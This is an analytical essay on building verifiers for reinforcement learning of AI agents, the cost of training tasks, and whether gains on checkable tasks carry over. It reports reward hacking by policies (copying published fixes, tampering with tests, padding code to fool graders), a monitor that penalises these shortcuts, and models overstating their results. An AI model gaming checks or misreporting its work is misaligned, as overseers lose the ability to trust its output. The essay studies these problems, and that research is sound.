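Suppose a user asks for a search box on a web page. A test suite can check thousands of attempts for correct search results, but it won't detect that the box covers the menu. A grader that sees the page may detect this, but a policy can learn to raise its scores from that grader by writing elaborate code. An engineer who tries out the page will probably catch both incorrect results and the covered menu, but can't try out every attempt in a training run.

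These are rough generalisations. Graders often miss part of what matters, as the rubric experiments showed, and the Qwen team's policies learned to get around test suites. The team tried to do better with four verifiers, each for a different kind of programming work.

### Test suites, with a filter and a monitor

The team builds bug-fixing tasks automatically from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Software takes a developer's past change and separates the fix from its tests. It then restores the code to its earlier state and keeps the task only if the tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code.

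This produces many tasks, but the tests don't always match the request. Some descriptions are only a few words long or refer to a private discussion that the agent can't read. Some tests pass only if the output exactly reproduces a spelling mistake the original developer made, so a correct solution would fail.

The team therefore built an agent that explores each task before training and judges whether the description is clear and whether the tests match it. They compared its judgments with human annotations, using a measure that combines precision and recall. The best version scored 81 out of 100 on whether the tests match the description and over 90 on clarity. Training only on the tasks it approved improved results on two of three versions of SWE-bench, a collection of real bug-fixing tasks, and made little difference on the third. Using the filter, the team also found that many tasks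 the policy never solved were faulty rather than hard.

Even a fair test suite checks only the final code, not how the agent arrived at it. An agent might look up the published fix or interfere with the tests. The team had already closed off several of these shortcuts, and most of the remaining ones were no longer associated with higher pass rates. But runs in which the agent retrieved an existing solution passed 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all runs. Although these were only 4.32% of runs, reinforcement learning makes successful behaviour more common.

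So the team added a monitor that reads the full record of each run, including the commands, the files opened and any use of the network. If a run matches a list of suspicious patterns, the monitor reduces its reward. Periodically during training, a reviewing agent inspects a sample of runs for new shortcuts and adds the recurring ones to the list.

With the filter and the monitor in place, wrongly earned passes fell from 28.57% to 0.56% on average, and honest passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The detailed results compare training with and without the monitor, so the monitor probably accounts for most of the change:

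| Test | Honest passes | Wrongly earned passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

Overseers want tools that read everything an agent did and flag misconduct. Here, such a tool also raised useful capability. The model passed fewer tasks in total but solved more tasks honestly, which makes it more useful because a user with a new bug has no published fix to copy.

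However, the gain in ability may be smaller than 20 points, because the unmonitored policy got no credit for a task on which it took a shortcut, even if it could have solved that task honestly. A fairer comparison would make shortcuts impossible for both policies and count their passes. The monitor also classified which passes were honest, so any shortcut it missed counted as an honest pass.

### A grader that operates the finished page

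Tests are less useful for web pages, where code can run without errors and still produce an ugly layout or a broken menu. The team's initial grader for these tasks scored the code and screenshots against a rubric averaging 25.9 items. On 671 tasks, it ranked eight models in much the same order as people, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of 15,698 head-to-head comparisons. Ties may explain part of the disagreement. Still, GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so a grader that ranks models well overall can give a poor reward.

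This grader had a more obvious weakness in training. The policy learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its score. The team's remedy was a grader that uses the page as a visitor would:

1. A model reads the page and the rubric and writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form.
2. A browser carries out the actions and records what happens.
3. Another model scores the recording and the code against the rubric.

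Writing the whole list of actions in advance costs less than choosing each one after seeing the last result, and it makes small errors less likely to build up. Policies trained with this grader scored higher on test tasks, and the length of their code stayed stable. The score depends mainly on how the page behaves, so padding the code does little to raise it.

The grader was also useful without reinforcement learning. The team sampled four attempts at each task, kept the one the grader rated highest, and trained a model to imitate the kept attempts. The model's score on a test judged by people rose from 78 to 84.

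### Learning from users' replies

People can usually judge work they asked for. *The Verification Horizon* describes 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at the company used a coding assistant for their daily work. The engineers rarely rated the assistant, but their replies often showed whether they accepted what it had done. "No, revert it" is a clear rejection, while moving straight on to a new request suggests that the last result was acceptable.

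A grader labelled each reply and had to cite the words that supported its label. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The grader also recorded whether a complaint was fair, since users sometimes reject work that did what they had asked.

The team trained the model directly on the labeled sessions, making the responses that users approved more probable and those they rejected less probable. It did not fit a reward model to the labels because it expected a stronger policy to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The resulting model solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a model that only imitated the sessions. On an internal software engineering test, the scores were 28.1% and 14.8%.

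Dropping the rejected responses from the imitation data lowered the model's average on three versions of SWE-bench from 41.8% to 37.2%. A response that a user rejected may still contain a lot of competent work. Giving these responses slightly less weight raised the average to 44.4%.

Calling the user the verifier slightly overstates the user's role, because a grader still has to interpret what the user meant, though this is much easier than judging the code itself. The method also favours companies whose assistants already have many users, because they can collect replies as part of ordinary business.

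### An agent that inspects a whole codebase

The most open-ended tasks ask for a complete program from a written description. Solutions can organise the code differently, and a full test suite might need hundreds of tests. The Qwen team had an agent turn the description into a checklist, examine the code, write and run its own tests, and give an overall score. The team checked the agent's scores on 104 tasks based on existing programs by comparing them with results from the original programs' test suites.

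Early versions of the agent read code without running it, or tested individual functions in a program that could not start. They sometimes repaired the code before marking it, or explained away a failed test. When the agent had to choose the best of up to four programs, instructions against these mistakes raised its accuracy from 57.9% to 67.4%. A longer list of rules lowered it to 59.6%, apparently because the model could no longer follow them all. The most accurate evaluator, Claude Opus 4.7 with the shorter instructions, chose correctly on 70.4% of tasks.

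Its effect on training was modest. A stronger in-house model wrote programs for a smaller model to imitate, and the team compared different ways of selecting them:

| Programs used for training | Final score |
|---|---|
| None | 11.41 |
| 9,139 chosen at random | 21.61 |
| 9,139 that the evaluating agent approved | 23.52 |
| All 19,050 | 24.75 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the stronger model. The evaluating agent added 1.91 points, less than the team gained by using all the programs. Even that difference is uncertain, because the score of the run with all 19,050 programs varied by more than three points between saved versions of the model.

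Reinforcement learning would require more from the evaluator than this kind of filtering does. A filter can discard some good programs as long as it rejects most of the bad ones. For GRPO, the evaluator must also rank attempts consistently and not give them all the same low score.

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward keeps working as a policy improves, so developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers. Evidence from rubrics suggests the same.

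### Checking what an agent leaves behind

Much office work involves changing a company's records. If a customer asks for a refund on one item in an order, an agent might say it has made the refund when it hasn't, or it might refund the wrong item. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a system from Microsoft and several universities that checks the records themselves.

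Each attempt starts with a fresh copy of a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a set of company rules. A language model plays the customer and reveals some details only if the agent asks for them. When the conversation ends, programs check that the agent made the required changes and no others. The reward is 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise, so an agent that refunds the right item but also cancels the rest of the order gets 0. The agent can reach the correct result in any way, because the checks don't depend on the order of its actions.

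The test set has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and support for employees of a bank and a consulting firm. For 30 of them, a rubric also covers the agent's final reply. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on separate tasks with GRPO, and its success rate on a single attempt rose from 51.70% to 60.78%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.31%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 66.50%. Qwen's gain was largest in bank support, from 47.88% to 62.40%, and smallest in retail, from 64.03% to 67.91%.

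The model was a good candidate for this training. Before training, it solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 10.93% every time. Many groups of attempts would therefore contain both successes and failures, which GRPO needs. Reliability is also much of what a business would pay for, since a refund system that works only on some attempts is of little use to a customer.

*BIRD-RL* (2026) applies a similar method to database programming. It uses 5,000 tasks across 13 subject areas and bases rewards on running the agent's code. Companies are also starting to use ordinary programs to evaluate agents in their own businesses, according to The Information's *How Companies Are Using Old-School Software to Grade AI Agents*.

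### What a training task costs

If verifiers become less useful as policies improve, laboratories need a continuing supply of new ones, which they usually buy as part of an environment. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at laboratories and suppliers for a post published by the research group Epoch AI, apparently in early 2026. Most prices they heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task. A very complex software task could cost $20,000, but this was rare.

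Simulated software costs more. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* puts the price of a replica website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds, which would come to at least several million dollars. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees cited a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complicated product such as the messaging program Slack. A copy can be used for hundreds of tasks. Suppliers charge four to five times as much for exclusive use.

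The computing power used to train on a task can cost as much as the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 for one training run and $2,400 for five. Mechanize takes the figure of 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reported 16 attempts per question for R1-Zero, which would reduce the five-run total to $600. Either total is high enough for a faulty verifier to waste a good deal of money. Mechanize supplies training tasks, so it benefits if buyers conclude that cheap tasks waste money.

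The people Barber and Denain spoke to consistently said resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality in an environment. One founder said checking for reward hacking takes many rounds of revision. Commercial buyers are therefore already paying for one of the main qualities overseers want in a verifier.

Buyers also want tasks of the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested discarding a task when the success rate reached about 70%. As models improve, their developers have to replace the tasks. Jerry Wu, who runs the supplier Halluminate, estimates that environments must become about twice as complex every six to eight months to remain useful for training the best models.

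### Budgets and suppliers

The largest reported figure for spending on environments is Anthropic's. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that the company had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts actual spending much lower, in the tens of millions of dollars a year, but expected it to grow quickly. That estimate covers only outside suppliers of coding and computer-use environments, so it excludes the many environments that laboratories build themselves.

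SemiAnalysis estimates that each leading laboratory spends about $1 billion a year on training data produced by people, according to a Chinese-language news report, *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元* (張, 2026). This presumably includes expert-written rubrics and marks for training graders, but no separate public figure seems to exist for either.

These sums are still small compared with spending on computing power. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that the company planned to spend $32 billion on training models that year. The two figures may cover different costs, but $1 billion would be about 5% of the first and 3% of the second.

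Suppliers have still grown quickly. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026), published in Fortune in October, reported that Halluminate had nine employees and annualised revenue in the middle eight figures, or very roughly $50 million. According to Wu, its customers include four of the five leading American laboratories with closed models. The company tests models on financial work and builds environments around their failures. In one simulated company acquisition with 88 tasks, the best of seven models averaged 51%.

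Larger data companies are moving into the same business. According to Shao, Scale AI said in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved reinforcement learning environments. Snorkel AI sells both datasets and environments, and its annualised revenue rose from about $20 million to over $350 million in a year, according to 張. Deutscher (2026) reported Snorkel's latest funding in September in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*. In July, Dina (2026) reported in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that the backers of Bespoke, another environment builder, included people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

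Some of this work is public. The company Prime Intellect hosts an open collection of environments and offers bounties for new ones, including AI research tasks and questions from textbooks. Li and colleagues released ThinkingBox with its test tasks and training code. Snorkel has set aside $3 million, less than 1% of its annualised revenue, for open datasets, benchmarks and evaluation tools.

There appears to be no public total for spending by laboratories, charities and governments on verifiers meant mainly for oversight, so outsiders cannot calculate its share. It is probably small. A $10 million research programme would be large for a university group, but that is 1% of the sum Anthropic discussed and about a fifth of Halluminate's annualised revenue. Laboratories have strong commercial reasons to buy better verifiers whether or not safety researchers build any, which limits how much safety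 research on verifiers could speed up capabilities.

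## Do gains on checkable tasks carry over to tasks that are hard to check?

The value of a new verifier depends on how much a model can learn without it. Suppose training against a good grader for legal drafting would raise a model's score from 40 to 60. If training on mathematics and code has already raised the score to 58, the new grader adds only 2 points. If that earlier training raised it only to 42, the grader adds 18. Verifiers for new fields would hardly speed up capabilities if gains from mathematics and code carried over completely, but if none carried over, the supply of verifiers would limit how quickly AI improves at most kinds of work.

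The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) notes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that suppliers build separate environments to teach models to use a web browser or to write financial models in Excel. He argues that this approach makes little sense if models will soon learn the way people do. On its own, laboratories' spending on these environments is only weak evidence that gains carry over poorly, because environments cost little compared with computing power. A laboratory might buy them for skills that its models would have gained a little later anyway.

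### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested carry-over directly. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems with GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers. They trained another copy to imitate correct solutions that a larger model had written for the same problems. Then they gave both copies 12 tests, four in each of three groups:

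| Group of tests | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning (conversation, common sense, following instructions, spotting false claims) | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

The copy trained with reinforcement learning improved on all 12 tests. The copy trained by imitation improved at mathematics almost as much but got worse at all four tasks in the last group. Huan and colleagues also examined over 20 existing open-weight models and found that in most of those that did well at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other fields. Gains consistently carried over better in models trained with reinforcement learning than in models trained by imitation.

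The gains behind these averages are very uneven, however. Two thirds of the gain in other reasoning comes from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The imitating copy scored slightly higher still, so the base model may have had a simple problem that any further training would fix, such as giving answers in the wrong form. Elsewhere, reinforcement learning added 15.1 points on hard science questions and 10.9 on programming, but only 2.6 on medical questions and 0.8 on following instructions.

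Huan and colleagues measure carry-over by dividing the average relative gain on a group of tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. They report about 80% for other reasoning and 29% for tasks that need little reasoning. But the same gain in points is a larger relative gain when the starting score is low, and one test in each group, planning in the first and conversation in the second, started at about 10%. Leaving out these two tests lowers carry-over to about 15% for other reasoning and about 5% for tasks that need little reasoning.

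Reinforcement learning may have its advantage because it trains the model on its own attempts and so changes it less than copying another model's text does. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed token probabilities much less than imitation did. Many of the tokens it affected were logical words such as "But" and "So", while imitation also shifted many words unrelated to the task. A habit of stopping to reconsider, which such words suggest, could plausibly help in subjects other than mathematics. Their measurements of the models' internal activity fit this explanation less well. On tasks that need little reasoning, the two kinds of training shifted that activity by almost the same amount, although the test scores differed by 32 points.

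A larger limitation for this question is that Huan and colleagues scored every test by accuracy, so they measured carry-over from one checkable task to others. They did not test whether the model trained on mathematics gave better advice or wrote better stories.

Gains can carry over only slightly, even between checkable tasks. DeepSeek's R1 excelled at contest programming but hardly improved at software engineering, where DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning. Motwani and colleagues also found that training on one quality of a story can stop improving the story as a whole.

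### One curve or two?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, 2026, argues that AI is already speeding up its own development. It calls a stall in progress unlikely because every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". The Oxford researcher Toby Ord replied that hard-to-check tasks follow a different curve, with a lower plateau.

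These two positions are difficult to tell apart while scores are low. Suppose that two abilities follow S-shaped curves, one with a ceiling of 100% and the other with a ceiling of 50%:

score = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(m − t))

Here t is time and m is the time at which the score reaches half of its ceiling. With m at 4 for the higher curve and about 3.3 for the lower one, the scores are:

| Time | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 50% |
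|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 12% | 11% |
| 3 | 27% | 21% |
| 4 | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 73% | 42% |
| 6 | 88% | 47% |

The first three readings are almost identical, so someone who saw only those would reasonably conclude that both abilities were on the same curve. Scores that rise together are therefore weak evidence against Ord's view until at least one hard-to-check ability has reached a fairly high level.

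On the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic staff give to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the measured success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. If the measure is sound, it rules out a plateau below 76%. But a Claude model judges which sessions succeeded, and Anthropic notes that the rate can also move when people change what they ask for.

Problems that are "open-ended" in Anthropic's sense can also be easy to check. Anthropic uses the term for problems with no clear specification, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. In its example, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting. Nobody knew the answer in advance, but anyone could check it afterwards by reproducing the crash and confirming that the fix worked. Success at such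 tasks shows that skill carries over to unfamiliar problems, but not that it carries over to problems whose solutions are hard to check.

Another test comes closer to measuring judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn in an investigation. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between that suggestion and the researcher's own choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons and the best of April 2026 won 64%, each with a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose moments when the researchers had erred, so the result doesn't show that the model has better judgment than they do in general.

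Anthropic also says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue. The two sides seem to agree that a gap exists now but disagree about whether it will close. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be an ability that models lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes and solving riddles. These precedents may be weak evidence about training against checkers, because models could have learned to explain jokes mainly from larger amounts of text.

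Anthropic also argues that because most progress in AI is incremental, automating everything except the choice of direction would still speed up research a great deal. This argument does not depend on who is right about the curves. If it is correct, poor carry-over to judgment would slow AI development less than one might expect.

Ord's earlier essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, gives a reason to expect limits. When a model learns to predict text, it can learn from every token. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, it may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives one bit of information, the amount in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If the model succeeds only 5% of the time, a pass-or-fail reward carries about 0.29 bits per attempt on average.

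So little information probably couldn't teach a model a new profession from scratch, but it might strengthen a general habit the model already has, such as checking its work, and that habit could carry over to many tasks. The inefficiency means that training takes more compute, but it doesn't settle how far the resulting skill extends.

### Tasks that cannot be repeated cheaply

Some tasks are easy to check but still hard to train on. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asks why AI has been slow to learn to operate a computer. It is usually clear whether an agent ordered the right item or submitted a tax return, so verifier's law would predict faster progress. Patel answers that a task must also be "grindable", meaning a developer can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that behaves the same way every time and can restart from the same point.

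Coding meets this condition. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a program with a missing feature and compare what they do. The agents can't all practise the same purchase on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of websites instead, but this takes a lot of labour, which helps explain the prices of simulated software. Patel accepts that the slow progress has other causes. Early training includes less high-quality visual material, and an hour of video takes up about as much of a model's memory as 1 million tokens of text.

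Building a company, winning a court case and helping a candidate win an election are much harder to repeat. The outcome may take months or years to arrive, and a developer can't rerun an election a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. In GRPO, each group would contain only one attempt, with no others to compare it with, so even a perfect verifier of election results would make little difference to training.

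Patel describes the labs' current approach as a bet that enough practice in simulated environments will produce a general problem-solver, which could then learn hard-to-check tasks from its instructions and experience within one session. Patel considers it an open empirical question whether training on checkable tasks generalises that well. One reason for doubt is a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when it serves users with long ones. If skill doesn't carry over from short tasks to long ones, it may not carry over from office tasks to running a business. Patel admits that this may read too much into the remark, which could be about a technical limit on how models handle long texts.

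The essay also describes a way to learn without an outside verifier, called on-policy self-distillation:

1. A model works with a user for a long time, perhaps a week, and gathers experience in its context.
2. The version with all this experience acts as a teacher, and the model without it acts as the student.
3. Training adjusts the student to make the same token-by-token predictions as the teacher, so that the lessons remain after the session ends.

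This would give the model much more to learn from than a single reward at the end. If it worked well, developers would depend less on environments. But in Patel's example, the user gives a thumbs up or thumbs down at the end of the week, and the model keeps only the lessons from approved sessions. The user is still a verifier, with all the weaknesses of human approval. Existing products that learn from use rely on very large numbers of similar judgments. The code-completion model in the programming tool Cursor, for example, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which edits people accept.

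Coding skill may also help indirectly. Patel expects rapid progress in computer use once AI can build faithful copies of applications by itself. These copies would make computer use easier to practise, even if none of the coding skill carried over directly, but they wouldn't help with elections.

### Where experts judge the work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is known for estimating the length of software tasks that models can complete. In November 2026 it added more open-ended tasks, some meant to test judgment. Its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue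 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review.

METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. It also had models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Both tasks resemble work on verifiers, since designing an evaluation means deciding what to measure and how to score it, and scoring arguments is what a grader does. If models remain poor at both, people will have to keep building the verifiers for this kind of work.

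But a count of zero useful designs is weak evidence about progress, because the designs could have improved a great deal without reaching the standard METR's staff require. Both curves in the earlier table would give a score near zero at the start.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a stronger position than METR's results support. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They say most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verified results, and so may give a false impression of how close automation is. In their own project, CRUX, agents carry out open-ended research instead. In the first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

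The rejections are good evidence of a gap, but Kapoor and colleagues would need comparable results from earlier models to show that it is growing. They plan to repeat the evaluation as models improve. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, but they think the speed of AI's transformation of society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change.

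*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time with figures from OpenAI's and Google's own use of agents. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

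But tasks at work differ from benchmark tasks in many ways. They may have vague instructions, depend on undocumented knowledge or involve old and complicated code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code that serves models to users. Such code should be fairly easy to test, so difficulty of checking is probably not the main reason for the gap. Naam's comparison is evidence that skill on benchmarks carries over poorly to real work, but it is weaker evidence that skill on checkable tasks carries over poorly to tasks that are hard to check.

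### Freelance projects, forecasts and a new training method

Results on paid freelance work look much better for AI. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge their work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

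Clients judge a design or a video on more than a program can check, so a rise of nearly 39 points is hard to reconcile with a low, fixed ceiling on all such work. But the rise doesn't settle what would happen on work where people agree less about quality. Judging a freelance project is much easier than deciding whether a research direction is promising, because evaluators have a brief and a finished product they can compare with a professional's.

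AI forecasting has also improved quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting site. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

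No one can check a forecast when it is made, and forecasts about politics or business involve a good deal of judgment. Forecasts are scored against events, so confident writing doesn't raise the score as it can with a grader. But forecasts are only slow to check, and a developer can avoid the wait by using old questions, provided that the model hasn't already read about the outcomes. A bot could therefore have learned forecasting from direct practice, and its success would then be ordinary progress on a checkable task.

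The clearest recent failure also involved a task with a measurable result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

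The models could measure how well each of their ideas worked, so they did not fail for lack of a verifier. They seem to have had trouble thinking of a good enough idea. Their reports also overstated their achievements, although they could have checked their claims against an experimental score. Epoch AI's result is therefore better evidence that invention is difficult than that skills learned on checkable tasks fail to carry over to uncheckable ones.

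An experiment described by Anthropic went very differently. Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The lower limit on performance was the weak supervisor's own score, and the upper limit was the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents had become very good at raising a score that imperfectly measured what researchers wanted to know.

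### Why the cause is hard to isolate

A higher score on hard-to-check work can have several causes:

total gain = carry-over from checkable tasks + training with graders on similar work + a better base model + more search and better tools

Only the first term measures how far gains on checkable tasks carry over. The 39-point rise on the Remote Labor Index is a total across different models from different developers, and nobody outside the laboratories can separate it into these terms. Developers now use graders to train models on web pages, office tasks and writing, so some of the rise probably came from practice on similar projects. Larger models and longer working times may explain much of the rest. The terms can also depend on one another, because a better base model may learn more general lessons from the same mathematics problems.

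The same problem affects forecasting. The bots' improvement over a year could have come from better general reasoning, practice on old questions or better software for finding news. Metaculus compares the bots' predictions with those of professionals, which shows who forecasts better. To isolate carry-over, it would need to compare bots that differed only in whether their models had trained on checkable tasks.

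Failures are no easier to interpret. METR's finding about evaluation designs doesn't show that training on mathematics and code contributed nothing, because the designs might have been worse without it. It also doesn't show that a grader for evaluation designs would fix the problem. If models lack good ideas, as they did in Epoch AI's test, a better way to score their ideas may help only slowly.

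Huan and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties by starting from one base model and changing only the training, but they tested the resulting models only on questions with known answers. No published experiment appears to combine this design with blind human judgments of open-ended work at a scale close to that of the best current models.

The evidence suggests that gains on checkable tasks partly carry over to tasks that are hard to check. Training on mathematics improved a model's answers in some other subjects but hardly changed them in others, and agents now do much freelance work that no program could grade. A new verifier should therefore help in most fields, though less than it would if models had to learn each field from scratch. It would probably help most where models still do badly and developers can repeat the practice cheaply. Judging arguments may be such a field, since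 a developer can collect expert grades for thousands of arguments and train on them repeatedly. Overseers also want their graders to have this skill.

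## Did earlier research on human oversight speed up AI capabilities?

Safety researchers have built verifiers before, and developers have used some of them to make models more capable. The best measure of their effect is the *counterfactual speed-up*, which is how much earlier a capability arrived than it would have without the work. If another team would have published the same method a month later, the speed-up is about a month at most, however useful the method was. Four cases have a public record: RLHF, supervision of each step in a model's reasoning, feedback from AI models, and games in which one model writes solutions and another checks them.

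### Why safety researchers built RLHF

Paul Christiano first wrote about training AI on human evaluations in 2015, and worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people, perhaps with AI assistance, to judge a model's actions and train it towards the ones they judged best. He expected basic versions of this to have problems, because people often can't predict what an action will lead to, and because a model might behave well until it could do serious harm too quickly for anyone to respond.

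Debate and similar methods were meant to address these problems. But before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in its deeper problems. He wanted to show it could work. His first project succeeded, but an early attempt with language models in 2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who hoped to move on to debate, started a larger team in 2018 that applied RLHF to language models. Some of its members later brought the method into OpenAI's products.

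In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano answered critics who thought this work had done more harm than good. He argued that safety research should account for only a small part of AI progress, because few people do it, they aren't trying to speed up AI, and extra effort in a busy field brings diminishing returns. He also thought RLHF mattered little commercially at that point, since training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He believed others would have adopted RLHF once it mattered more.

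Christiano also argued that if developers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they noticed. Researchers call this kind of unused potential an *overhang*. He expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, so he preferred slower progress at that stage to slower progress earlier.

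He also argued that harder oversight methods build on RLHF. Debate, for example, still needs a way to train a model on an expensive overseer's judgments. But he conceded that most of this later work did not succeed with GPT-3. He had expected it to start working with models about a hundredth of the size it turned out to need. Researchers could perhaps have lost little by waiting, which he considered the best argument against the value of his early work.

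### Days, weeks or months?

Christiano later made a rough guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and shortened the time to powerful AI by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that the effect was much larger. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and estimated that the release added about $10 billion of investment in AI, partly because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion and assumed it could vary by about half from year to year. He attributed half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, to how well products did. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that amount, which he found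 reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

Christiano accepted that $10 billion was plausible as a share of such a large total, since it would be an increase of only 2% to 5%. He and Habryka still disagreed about how much time this money would save:

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Speed-up | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work, 2017–2020 | A few days | He contributed a few tenths of a percent of progress in those years |
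| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | People would soon have noticed how good language models were |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks | The new money sped up general AI 3 to 5 times as much as ordinary AI spending, and the release may have made the race much worse |

These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, not for RLHF alone. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would be 4 to 8 weeks on his figures. The same share of Christiano's range would be half a week to 2 weeks, though he would have given RLHF less credit. Both figures would be smaller if another team would have developed RLHF soon afterwards.

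They also depend on the investment total, which another participant thought was too high. If the total was $100 billion, the same $10 billion would be a 10% increase, and Christiano's method of converting money into time would give a larger speed-up. All of these figures are informed guesses by people who had argued about RLHF for years, and nobody has measured the effect directly.

### Did ChatGPT need RLHF?

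Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations. In his view, it succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, at a time when few people knew how much language models had improved. He pointed to two earlier OpenAI models: text-davinci-002, trained without reinforcement learning, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. Direct comparisons of the two had found real but modest differences.

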